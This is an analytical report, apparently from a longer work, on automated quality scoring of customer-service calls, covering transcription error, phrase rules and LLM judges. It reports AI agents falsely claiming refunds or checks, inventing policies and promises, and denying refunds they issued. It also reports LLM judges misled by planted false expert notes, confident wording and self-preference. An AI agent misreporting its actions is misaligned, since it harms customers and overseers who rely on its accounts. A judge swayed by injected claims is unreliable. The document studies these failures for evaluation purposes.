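A speech recogniser first turns the recording into text. Its usual measure of quality is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, as Pulikodan, K and colleagues explain in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025):

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report an error rate of 11.2% for Observe.AI's speech recogniser on real calls. That is about one wrong word in nine, as when a customer says "please refund the account ending four five seven zero" and the recogniser writes "nine" for "five". At that rate, a call of 2,000 words would contain over 220 errors.

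Many of those errors are harmless, since a missing "um" won't change a score, but others affect the words that matter most. *Auto Review* (2025), a study of phone calls, found that recognisers added zeros to long codes, dropped digits and replaced rare names with common ones. A general-purpose model working directly from the audio made similar mistakes. *Beyond WER* (2026) gives the example of "tea break" turning into "the break", and also lists words in the transcript that nobody said.

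A person reading a transcript may not notice its errors. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), many of the wrong words sounded like the right ones and made sense in context. Even the best transcript in that study had two wrong place names.

Software next has to work out who said what. The system in *Avaya Conversational Intelligence* (2019) splits a recording by speaker and labels each speaker as customer or agent. Some scorecard questions depend on these labels. One question on Observe.AI's scorecard is whether the agent stated a customer's date of birth, address or similar details before the customer had given them. If the software attributes the customer's answer to the agent, a proper identity check looks like a privacy breach.

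Phrase rules are the simplest way to score the labelled text. They search for particular words and combine the results. The company in *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) built its own version, in which software tagged parts of each call by meaning and operations staff combined the tags into logical rules with severity levels.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead, so it can recognise wordings that nobody listed. *Text-Based Detection of On-Hold Scripts in Contact Center Calls* (2024) describes one that labels each phrase as the start of a hold, the end of a hold, or neither. The software then compares these phrases with the phone system's record of holds to find agents who skipped the script before a hold, or who asked the customer to wait but didn't register the hold.

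A language model can answer a new question without the new examples a classifier would need, so a manager can change what the software checks by rewriting a sentence. Observe.AI's prompt breaks each question into sub-criteria and instructs the model to list the evidence for each one and combine it before answering.

### One disclosure rule, two ways

Suppose the broadband company offers a discount to customers who renew. Before a customer accepts, the agent must tell her that the new contract lasts 24 months and that leaving early costs money. As a phrase search, the rule might be:

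> The agent says "24 months", "24-month" or "two years", and also says "exit fee", "leave early" or "early termination", both within the five minutes before the order time in the sales system.

As a question to a model, it might be:

> Did the agent tell the customer, before she agreed to renew, that the contract lasts 24 months and that leaving early costs money? Answer yes only if the agent stated both facts correctly and before she agreed. Quote the lines.

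The table shows how each might handle three invented calls.

| What the agent does | Did she follow the rule? | Phrase search | A model's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says before the order "you'd be with us until December 2028, and if you went sooner you'd pay off the rest" (24 months from the call) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says before the order "there's no exit fee on the 24-month contract" | No | Yes | No |
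| Explains both facts correctly, but ten minutes after the order | No | No | Quite possibly yes |

The phrase search fails on the first two calls because it matches words, not meanings. A longer list of phrases would fix the first call but not the second, where the agent uses all the right words to say something false. The search gets the third call right by using the order time. A model may find both facts in a long transcript but miss that they came too late. If the recogniser drops the word "no" from the second call, both methods will probably pass it.

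Some evidence suggests that models have trouble with this kind of task. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) used 50 real calls in which an AI agent phoned US insurers to check patients' cover for medicines, along with 1,000 synthetic ones. For most steps of a call, it assessed whether somebody stated the required information and whether one side had asked for it before the other gave it. If the insurer's employee mentions that a plan is active before the agent asks, the step passes on information but fails on procedure, a difference that a phrase search for "active" would miss.

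The models judged these points well when they received the right passage. They were much worse at finding the passages, and on real calls they seldom located every one correctly. The marking was strict, since most passages had to match line for line. A model that is one line off may still reach the right verdict, but an auditor who asks for the evidence behind it needs the right lines too.

### Phrase rules on AI agents

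Phrase rules work reasonably well on human agents because people forget things. If an agent leaves out the exit fee, a phrase search will usually show the omission.

An AI agent can recite every required sentence and still act wrongly. If the company writes the disclosure into the agent's instructions, or has the harness insert it word for word, nearly every call will pass, but a pass is very little evidence about the rest of the call. An agent can say "thank you, I've confirmed your identity" without looking anything up, or "I've refunded your £40" after sending the money to the wrong person. It can also invent a policy, and no phrase list could contain every policy an agent might invent.

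If the company lets the agent choose its own words, the agent may give a full and correct disclosure in wording that nobody listed, and the search will flag it. Phrase rules on AI agents therefore tend either to pass nearly everything or to raise many false alarms.

Keyword searches still have some uses. Searching all 500,000 conversations in a month for the exit fee costs little. If an update accidentally removed the exit fee disclosure from the agent's instructions, the share of calls containing it would fall sharply, and managers could see this within hours. Searches can also find words that the agent should never use.

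The hold-script system suggests a better design because it checks phrases against a second record, and that record against the phrases. For refunds, software could match every "I've refunded" to a successful request in the action log, and every successful request to a message telling the customer about it. The first check would catch agents that claimed refunds they hadn't issued, and the second would catch agents that issued a refund and then denied it, as some did in Huyut's simulated bank.

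### What a voice agent's transcript records

A transcription error on a human agent's call affects only the score, because the agent acted on what she heard. Many AI voice agents act on the transcript, so the same error also affects the service.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, describes a design called a cascade, in which a recogniser turns the customer's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator reads the reply aloud. The model receives no audio, so it acts on the recogniser's text, which may differ from what the customer said.

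Suppose the broadband customer asks for her £40 to go to a different bank account and reads out the number. The recogniser transcribes a five as a nine, and the agent sends the money to the account number in the transcript. The transcript, action log and billing system all show the same wrong account, so comparing them would miss the error, although it would catch an ordinary misdirected refund. Only the recording contains the number she gave. A check of the name on the account might have stopped the payment, but a reviewer working from the transcript would pass the call.

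A low word error rate can hide serious transcription errors. Bogavelli and colleagues note that a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code has a nearly perfect score, though the code is useless. They therefore check separately whether the recogniser got names, dates and codes right. In a cascade, where a language model works from the recogniser's transcript, they judge the model's faithfulness against that transcript, so it isn't penalised for the recogniser's errors. A firm that used only this faithfulness measure could conclude that an agent had behaved perfectly even when transcription errors had led it to pay the wrong people.

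The agent's side of the transcript can be wrong too. In a cascade, it may be the text the model wrote, which the speech generator can misread. Bogavelli and colleagues use a model that accepts audio to check whether the agent spoke its codes, dates and sums correctly. Other voice agents process speech directly, without text in between, so a separate recogniser must produce any transcript afterwards. That transcript may correctly show what the customer said but not that the agent misunderstood her.

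Singh and colleagues gave their annotators the ideal version of each conversation next to the real one, which made recognition errors easier to trace, but firms have no such version of a live call. The broadband company could keep its recordings, run a second recogniser over the parts with account numbers, and send any mismatch to a person. In *Auto Review*, giving a model several alternative transcripts helped it extract the right details. But two recognisers may make the same mistake, so a reviewer should still listen to some calls where they agree.

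### How accurate automated scoring is

The broadest recent test comes from Dialpad, which sells business phone and contact-centre software. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared 22 models on data from the company's customers. Thirteen were ordinary language models, which generate text. The other nine were decision models, which take a question and a fixed list of answers and return one answer with a probability. None of the models were trained on the tasks or given worked examples.

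Two of the eight tasks resemble a scorecard. In one, the models answered 1,036 yes/no questions about service quality on 187 calls. In the other, they answered 2,938 questions about whether the agent had completed a particular step, such as verifying the caller's identity, on 263 calls.

Qwen-3.8-27B did best on quality questions, matching the stored answer 88.1% of the time, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did best on procedural steps, at 87.5%. A model's size mattered more than its type. Most of the larger models of both types scored within a few points of the best, while the weakest small ones scored about 75%.

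A model that is 88% accurate per question would get all ten questions on a form right only 28% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster on difficult calls, so the real figure may be higher. Laskar and colleagues do not report sensitivity or false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear whether the models mostly missed faults or wrongly flagged good calls.

Three decision models (JEV, OpenJev and Clef) were more accurate when they gave their answer a high probability. They were right 91% to 96% of the time when the probability was at least 0.9, so these probabilities could help a firm decide which answers people should check.

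Both tasks allowed only "yes" or "no", but real forms also need "not applicable". In a different task that had such an option, eight of the nine decision models recognised only 6% to 27% of the customer requests that matched none of the listed purposes, compared with 85% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Similar models might well answer "yes" or "no" about the refund procedure for a call without a refund, though the study did not test this.

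The largest doubt is whether the stored answers are correct. Laskar and colleagues took them from Dialpad's operational data and acknowledge that nobody documented how they were produced. They could come from careful reviewers, hurried ones or an earlier automated system. If 10% of the answers were wrong, a perfect model would score only 90%. A model that repeated the mistakes in the data would score higher than one that corrected them. Even answers from trained staff may contain many unnoticed errors, as they did at the US tax service. COPC is right that firms must link automated results to manual ones, but this only helps if somebody has checked the manual results.

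### Dialpad's test on AI agents' work

Laskar and colleagues also had the models judge 8,600 conversations in which an AI agent tried to resolve a support issue by following a set workflow. They gave the models the agent's instructions, the policies, the conversation and the log of tool calls, which is better evidence than most human reviewers get.

Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had claimed an action it didn't perform. The judge also rated the agent from 1 to 5 on following the workflow, using tools correctly, keeping within its limits ("guardrail compliance"), communicating well and working efficiently. A fixed rule turned these answers into a pass or fail. To pass, the agent had to either complete the task, transfer the customer appropriately or correctly recognise that the request was out of scope. It also had to score at least 4 for following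 the workflow and not claim any action it hadn't performed.

The reference marks came from language models, not people. The study measured how well each judge agreed with a stronger language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, and then with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each agreement figure below is the average of seven scores, using kappa for the two verdicts (pass or fail, and task completion) and rank correlation for the five ratings. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

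| Model | Type | Quality questions right | Procedural questions right | Agreement with GPT-6.1-Sol on AI agents' work | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Generates text | 88.1% | 87.2% | 0.69 | Run locally |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Generates text | 84.2% | 86.7% | 0.73 | $2.00 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Generates text | 86.9% | 87.0% | 0.58 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6-Luna-Decisions | Decision | 87.0% | 85.4% | 0.61 | $0.25 |
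| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision | 85.4% | 86.4% | 0.58 | $0.22 |
| JEV | Decision | 86.6% | 87.1% | 0.66 | $0.10 |

GPT-5.6-Luna, an ordinary language model, had the highest agreement, at 0.78. Small models did far worse. A tiny decision model called lev agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on 83% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but its kappa was only 0.15.

Agreement also depended on what the judges rated. For 20 of the 22 models, guardrail compliance had the lowest correlation of the five ratings. JEV's correlation with GPT-6.1-Sol was 0.85 on communication but 0.30 on guardrails, and even GPT-5.6-Luna's fell from 0.89 to 0.68. One possible reason is that most agents kept within their limits. Rank correlation tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the same. Even so, whether an agent exceeded its authority matters more in an audit than how well it communicated.

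The two reference models agreed with each other at only 0.62. This figure seems to cover all of the study's judging tasks, including ratings of AI-written call summaries, not just ratings of the agents' work. Either at least one reference was wrong fairly often, or the questions had no clear answer. Switching references barely changed the ranking of the judges, which suggests that the study is a good guide to which cheap model best imitates an expensive one. But it can't show how often any of the models was right, because that requires reference marks from people or records.

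Judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears. When models chose the better of two AI-written summaries or action lists, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions picked the first one shown for 46% of pairs, then switched to the other when the order was reversed. A firm that compares two versions of an agent this way should run each comparison in both orders.

Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from using an automated judge on every conversation. At the prices in the table, one judgement on each of 500,000 conversations would cost between $50 and $1,000. Asking ten separate questions per conversation might cost ten times that, and long tool logs would add more. Reviewing the same conversations by hand, at half an hour each, would take 250,000 hours. The prices exclude transcription and the people who check the judge, who will probably cost much more than the judge.

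### Details that should not change the score

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested how fairly 18 models judge agents' calls, using 3,000 real calls from 12 industries and 30 scorecard questions. They changed details that should not affect the verdict, such as the agent's name, the politeness of the wording or notes about the agent's past work, and counted how often the verdict flipped between yes and no. Another model checked that rewritten calls kept their meaning, and people audited the results.

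Each model's average flip rate across all the changes was between 5.4% and 13.0%. The table gives the rate for particular changes, averaged over the 18 models.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt, run again) | 3.8% |
| Agent's name, to suggest another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Strength of empathy | 7.9% |
| Past QA scores, added to the prompt | 9.0% |
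| Customer's status, added to the prompt | 9.6% |
| Agent's name plus phrases that suggest another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Past coaching notes, added to the prompt | 16.4% |

Coaching notes had by far the largest effect. A model given the note "needs more empathy" may look for a lack of empathy, as a supervisor might. Firms can avoid this by leaving such notes out of the prompt. For an AI agent, they would leave out comments on earlier versions, since a judge told that the last version mishandled refunds may be too likely to report the same fault again. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped less. Across eight models given this instruction, the flip rate fell by at most 4.2 points, and it rose slightly for one model.

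Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same verdicts every time it received the same prompt, but reversed 10.6% of them when irrelevant details changed, so repeating a judgement won't reveal this problem.

The study also measured accuracy on the original calls, using the majority answer of three trained annotators as the reference for each question. The 18 models matched these answers between 66% and 94% of the time, averaging 82%. Most of the models in Dialpad's test are newer than these, so current models may do better.

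Even a perfectly accurate automated judge would miss errors that its questions don't cover. Observe.AI's question on whether the agent resolved the issue has two sub-criteria: the agent provides a resolution or a full explanation by the end of the call, and the customer acknowledges it with a word such as "okay" or "thanks". The customer whose £40 went to a stranger hears that all is well and says thank you, so the correct answer on this form is yes. Software can give the same answer for every such call.

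### Politeness and AI agents

AI agents are polite on almost every call, so a judge that rewarded politeness would overrate them. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that style had only a modest effect, and they describe the models as unexpectedly robust to it. Changes in politeness flipped 6.9% of verdicts and changes in empathy flipped 7.9%, while rerunning the same prompt flipped 3.8%.

Some of those flips may have been correct. Twenty of the 30 questions were subjective. One asked whether the agent had matched the customer's tone, and the right answer was "no" if the agent sounded scripted or overly formal, so making an agent more formal could rightly change the answer.

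The study tested human agents' calls, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference. The flip rate counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether politeness raises or lowers scores. If politeness raises them, human staff would gain only on some calls, while an AI agent would gain on nearly all. Comparing the AI agent's scores across months or versions would not reveal this gain, because every figure would include it. The gain would show up only in comparisons with staff, making the AI agent look better than it is.

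A firm could measure this on its own calls with much the same method. It would take a few hundred AI-agent conversations with known faults, remove the apologies and thanks while keeping every fact and action, and have the judge score both versions. If the judge failed noticeably more of the plain versions, the polite wording had been causing it to miss faults.

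## LLM judges scoring AI agents' conversations

A judge that scores a human agent's call usually has only a transcript. For an AI agent, the harness can also log every tool call for the judge to check, and a firm could even let the judge query the billing system. Whether a judge can do a careful reviewer's job on every conversation therefore depends on which records and systems the firm lets it use and what the firm tells it to check.

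### What a judge receives and returns

Some judges receive only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Others receive the whole transcript, sometimes with the action log. A few can also inspect the systems the agent worked on.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a case from Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by Meituan. On 1 August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia complained that Keeta had charged her for an order but never confirmed it. The AI agent looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and told her that order had no refund request. She replied that she meant a new dessert order. The agent agreed, then showed her a card for the old order again. She clicked "confirm", and the agent sent her to a human specialist without ever checking the dessert order.

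| What a judge receives | What it could conclude about this case |
|---|---|
| The request and the last reply | The agent apologised and referred her to a specialist, which looks reasonable |
| The transcript, including the cards | The agent kept the wrong order after she corrected it |
| The transcript and the action log | The lookup tool kept returning the wrong order, so the model may not be solely to blame |

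Keeta's inspection used the fullest of these records, plus the order data and the policy in force. One step screened conversations for signs of a fault, another analysed the suspicious ones and tied each conclusion to evidence, and a separate reviewer challenged the analysis. An outside model ran all three steps, so the agent's own model never judged itself. The inspection also withheld earlier quality scores and the name of the model that served the customer.

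The inspection confirmed the fault and traced it to the first lookup of the wrong order. It took 18.5 minutes, not much less than a person might need, but software can inspect many conversations at once. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how often people agree with the inspection's verdicts.

Judges also differ in what they return. Keeta's inspection can end in a confirmed fault, expected behaviour, an inconclusive result or a failed inspection. A judge limited to yes or no must pick one even when the record lacks the evidence to decide. Other judges add a confidence score, the type of fault and the step where it occurred, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start.

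The firm must also decide how much of the conversation the judge may use for each verdict. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) has its judge label each turn using only what came before it. Otherwise, the judge might mark an agent down for not knowing something the customer mentioned only later.

### Reading the reply and reading the steps

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge misses when it receives only the agent's reply. The study used a simulated support desk with a fixed procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate, and reply. A script followed the procedure perfectly, and a program then inserted one fault at a time, so the correct verdict on every run was known without human labelling.

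The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults left the reply exactly as it was:

- looking up the order again when the agent should have read the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- refunding without the eligibility check
- refunding the wrong amount

In the other two, the agent stopped too early or added an invented promise to its reply.

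A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, received only the request and the reply. This text was the same with and without each of the four hidden faults, so the judge could not have detected them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, and flagged the clean versions of those runs just as often. These rates therefore do not measure its sensitivity to the faults.

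Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones. A result of 0 means that the judge flags both equally often, and 1 means that it flags every faulty version and no clean ones. The table gives this difference for the four hidden faults when the same model receives different records and instructions.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
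|---|---|---|
| **Receives the reply only** | 0 | About 0 |
| **Receives every step** | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge needed the steps to detect these faults, and it also needed the right instruction to catch all of them. With both, it flagged all 200 of the runs with hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. (The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, since 100 clean runs is a small sample.)

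The same judge was poor at checking the reply itself. One faulty reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though the record mentioned no subscription. The judge went through the six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. Of the four invented promises, the judge flagged one, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it occurred, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

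A firm that gives its judge the action log should therefore still check separately whether every statement in the reply matches the record. Mohammadi did not test such a check, so it isn't clear how much it would help.

Model size mattered too. Given the same step-checking instruction, a judge based on an 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were worthless despite a sensitivity of 99%.

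In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found a similar advantage for fuller records with much stronger models. They had 25 versions of AI agents serve simulated airline and shop customers in about 3,700 conversations. One judge received the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored whether the agent had followed policy and solved the problem. Another received only the conversation and rated how satisfying it would have been for the customer.

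The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well each judge separated successes from failures. It is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge given the tool calls reached 0.73, and the one without them reached 0.49. The two judges also answered different questions, so the tool calls may not explain the whole gap.

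People did no better when they rated satisfaction. Three raters scored 150 of the conversations without knowing which had succeeded. Of those they rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). They gave a fairly good rating, 4.6 out of 7, to a conversation that had been cut off halfway through the task. If a firm tunes its judge to match customer satisfaction, the judge could therefore match those ratings accurately and still miss failed refunds.

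Even the better-informed judge was unreliable when agents had similar success rates. When two agents differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Firms face this kind of comparison whenever they choose between two successive versions of an agent.

### Confident endings

An agent that tells the customer "your refund has been processed" may convince the judge too. Advani, cited earlier for a study of false claims of success, tested this by removing parts of the agent's side of the conversation.

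The test used 295 conversations with simulated airline, shop and telecoms customers. The agent had succeeded in about a third of them, failed but claimed success in another third, and failed and admitted it in the rest. Five models judged whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows how well two of them separated false successes from real ones, again measured by AUC.

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
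|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, with tool results | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| The same, without the closing message | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Only the customer's requests and the tool results | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The whole conversation and a checklist | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| The whole conversation and the task's full specification | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The best result from any of the five judges was 0.64. Among agents that had failed, judges were much more likely to mark as failures those that admitted it than those that claimed success.

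Advani concludes that judges mistake confident wording for evidence. This seems to be part of the problem, since Claude did somewhat better without the closing message. But it can't be the main part, because Claude still scored only 0.61 with all of the agent's words removed. Claude must also have had trouble telling from the tool results whether the task was complete.

A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled conversations which words and phrases tend to accompany false success, and reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. It took about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge.

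Advani also reports that if each method flags 10% of conversations, the simple program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about 45% of the conversations in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the program's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of its conversations. The AUC figures are a better comparison because they don't depend on these shares, and the simple program still scores higher.

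The program's AUC fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop ones, or the reverse. An agent could also learn to avoid the telltale phrases. For refunds, comparing the agent's claims with the billing records would be more reliable than either method.

Mohammadi's judge caught every hidden fault, while Advani's judges did little better than chance, although both had the tool results. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. At Mohammadi's scripted support desk, a short procedure listed every step, and each faulty run departed from it once. Advani's agents made their own mistakes in longer tasks, where the result could be wrong even if each step looked sensible. When Mohammadi replaced the script with a model, the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that a rule-based check had marked as faulty.

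All five of Advani's judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may well do better, although the cheap models that a firm would run on every conversation may not.

### Judges that can look for themselves

A judge that can query the customer's account can check what the agent says, but it may still accept claims from someone else, as Brown, Pahwa and colleagues found in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). They gave four models tools to open files, query databases, run code or search the web, then had them judge whether other agents had completed tasks of those kinds. Each model judged each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

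The researchers then added a false note telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note made every judge reverse some of its correct verdicts, up to 40% of them, on every set of tasks.

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked some of them and passed the work. With the note, it made largely the same checks and found that the copying had succeeded, but it failed the work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

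In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight models more often cut their checks short or invented evidence. Telling a judge to investigate harder may not help, since the Claude models changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated longer.

A claim that a fault was present affected the judge far more than a request to check for one, and a claim from an expert had more effect than one from another LLM judge. When a reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the work and then raised a tentative doubt, the judge still reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

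None of these tasks involved customer service, but contact centres produce many such notes. The broadband company's software might flag a call through a keyword search, then pass the label "probable compliance failure" to the judge. Past coaching notes had a similar effect on the judges that Observe.AI tested. On four of the five sets of tasks in Brown and colleagues' study, false notes were more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. In a contact centre, this could cause many false alarms on calls that software had already flagged.

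Adding one line to the instructions, telling the judge that earlier reviews might be wrong and that it should reach its own conclusion, cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. It also reduced helpful reversals, with the share of wrong original verdicts that the judge corrected falling from 30% to 12%.

Firms could keep some of that benefit by giving the judge the evidence without the verdict. For example, they could include the customer's claim that she was charged twice, which the judge can check, but leave out that a supervisor failed the call, which mainly gives it an opinion to repeat. Keeta's inspection similarly withholds earlier scores.

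### People and judges on the same conversations

Singh and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr compared human annotators with LLM judges. Three trained annotators scored 242 conversations between customers and a voice agent, 120 about shop orders and 122 about phone service. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the same conversations using the same definitions. Depending on the condition, the agent had no information about the customer, a ready-made profile, or a profile inferred during the conversation.

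The table gives average scores for the telecoms conversations. The human scores come from one of the three annotators, whom the study used as its baseline.

| Measure | A higher score means | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | Less unnecessary back-and-forth | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Irreversible action safety | The agent confirmed more of its irreversible actions with the customer first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
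| Safety recall | The agent asked for confirmation in more of the cases that required it | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Success after a speech-recognition error | The agent more often reached the goal anyway | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

People and LLM judges roughly agreed on turn efficiency and disagreed most on safety. The agent confirmed nearly all of its irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, according to the annotator, but about one in five according to the judges.

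The study defines a higher safety score as a safer agent, so the judges' lower scores mean they were much harsher than the people. The study's discussion section describes the reverse, calling people "stricter" on safety and saying that GPT-5 flags too few unconfirmed actions. Readers who rely on it could conclude that these judges let dangerous agents through, when the scores suggest that they raise many false alarms.

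Singh and colleagues' proposed cause also explains harsh judging better than lenient judging. The judges sometimes marked an agent as failing to finish the job when it handed the customer over to a person, even though this was the safe action, for instance because her SIM card was locked. Another possibility is that people and judges scored calls without irreversible actions differently, because the safety measure for those calls is zero divided by zero.

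The other two annotators also gave high safety scores in telecoms, so the gap between human and LLM scores doesn't depend on one person. The gap was smaller in retail, where the baseline annotator's average for irreversible action safety was 0.69, compared with 0.51 from GPT-4.1 and 0.43 from GPT-5.

After speech-recognition errors, the judges were more lenient than the baseline annotator. In telecoms, they credited the agent with reaching the customer's goal about five or six times as often. They may have relied on the agent's own account of the result, as Advani's judges seem to have done, though the annotators also differed a lot among themselves on this measure.

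Speech-recognition errors mostly affected names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. The recogniser got some phone numbers wrong even when customers gave them in the format the agent had requested. The agent then asked again, and more of these calls ended with a transfer to a person. Spelling out a name didn't always help.

The annotators who traced such errors got through 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day, or one every 24 to 36 minutes. They read each real conversation alongside an ideal version, marked each recognition error and counted the turns the agent needed to recover.

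Singh and colleagues measured agreement on averages across conversations, which can hide disagreement about individual ones. If a reviewer and a judge each pass half of the calls, their averages match even if they disagree on every call. So the close match on turn efficiency doesn't show that people and judges agreed about any particular call.

One annotator's average retail scores were also identical under all three conditions, on all twelve measures. Each condition had its own 40 conversations, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and those scores can't serve as an independent check. The share of necessary clarifications that the agent asked for can't exceed 1, but five of the annotators' telecoms averages for it do, as does one of their averages for safety recall. The annotators may have counted questions that the agent didn't need to ask.

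GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both 2025 models, so the gap in telecoms could be smaller or larger with a current judge. A firm would learn more by repeating the comparison on its own calls and publishing the verdict on each call.

### Errors that judge and agent share

Suppose the broadband company's agent miscounts the days and wrongly tells a customer that her 14-day return period has ended. A judge running on the same model may count the days the same way and pass the answer, as the second copy of the model probably did with loan withdrawals in Huyut's simulated bank.

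Asking the same judge again is unlikely to fix this. Mohammadi took three verdicts per run from the 14-billion-parameter judge and used the majority. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and the judge did not flag 32 of those even once. The extra verdicts tripled the cost with no measurable improvement.

Mohammadi used the same model as both the support agent and the judge, and the judge missed 7 of the 13 faulty runs. In all seven, the agent stopped after looking up the order and gave an answer that sounded like a resolution. The judge may have missed these failures because it had the same weaknesses as the agent, but an unrelated judge might have missed them too, and none scored these runs.

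A judge may also prefer its own style, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the effect. Bodhwani and colleagues studied conversations much like those of a contact centre and found that judges gave agents from their own model family an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

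*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 as the main judge of how well AI agents handled customers' complaints. GPT-5 was also one of those agents, and it scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly above itself. GPT-5 may still have favoured itself, since an unrelated judge might have put DeepSeek-V4-Pro further ahead.

Other researchers doubt that judges favour answers because they wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that can't solve a hard problem may accept anyone's wrong answer, including its own. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that the judge accepts its own wrong answers more often than those of a similarly capable model. A judge's preference for its own model family can also be justified if that family's answers are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

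The strongest evidence against self-preference comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models rated sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told which model had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

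Most of these results are compatible if judges favour a familiar style. That would explain why the preference persisted in the medical study when names were hidden, and why it disappears when the task involves no style. However, the studies conflict over the effect of labels, since revealing the author's identity did not strengthen the preference in the medical study.

A contact centre can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent's. This may not be enough, because *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them. Narrow questions should also help, such as whether the refund matches the request in the log. They leave less room for style to affect the answer than a rating of service quality from 1 to 5, though none of these studies compared the two.

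No choice of model protects against an error in the record itself, such as a wrongly transcribed account number.

### People and judges, fault by fault

The table below gives the main figures on how well people and LLM judges score different kinds of fault. The figures come from different conversations and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Some of the repeatability figures cover a whole form or several kinds of question. "No figure" means the evidence covered so far doesn't include one. The largest gap is in the row on hidden faults, because none of these studies measured how well human reviewers find them in an action log.

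| Type of fault | Scorer | Agreement or accuracy | Repeatability | Known bias | Time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed opening or closing procedure | People | Kappa of 0.54 to 1.00 (Danieli and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 when two supervisors rescored calls | No figure | No figure |
| | Judges | Up to 87.5% match with stored answers on procedural steps (Laskar and colleagues) | 3.8% of verdicts change on a rerun (Mayilvaghanan and colleagues) | Coaching notes change 16.4% of verdicts | No figure |
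| Poor tone or listening | People | Kappa of −0.13 to 0.65 (Danieli and colleagues) | 55% of marks the same after four weeks (Smits and colleagues) | A good overall impression may raise every mark; untested | No figure |
| | Judges | Correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with people's satisfaction ratings (Bodhwani and colleagues) | No figure | Politeness changes some verdicts, direction unknown | No figure |
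| Wrong or invented information | People | Tax reviewers caught roughly 39% to 48% of calls with errors (TIGTA) | No figure | Fluent answers may escape notice; untested | No figure |
| | Judges | 9 of 50 invented promises flagged (Mohammadi) | Most misses recur in all three of three verdicts | Flags one wording and misses others | About 10 seconds |
| Skipped check or wrong amount, visible only in the log | People | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
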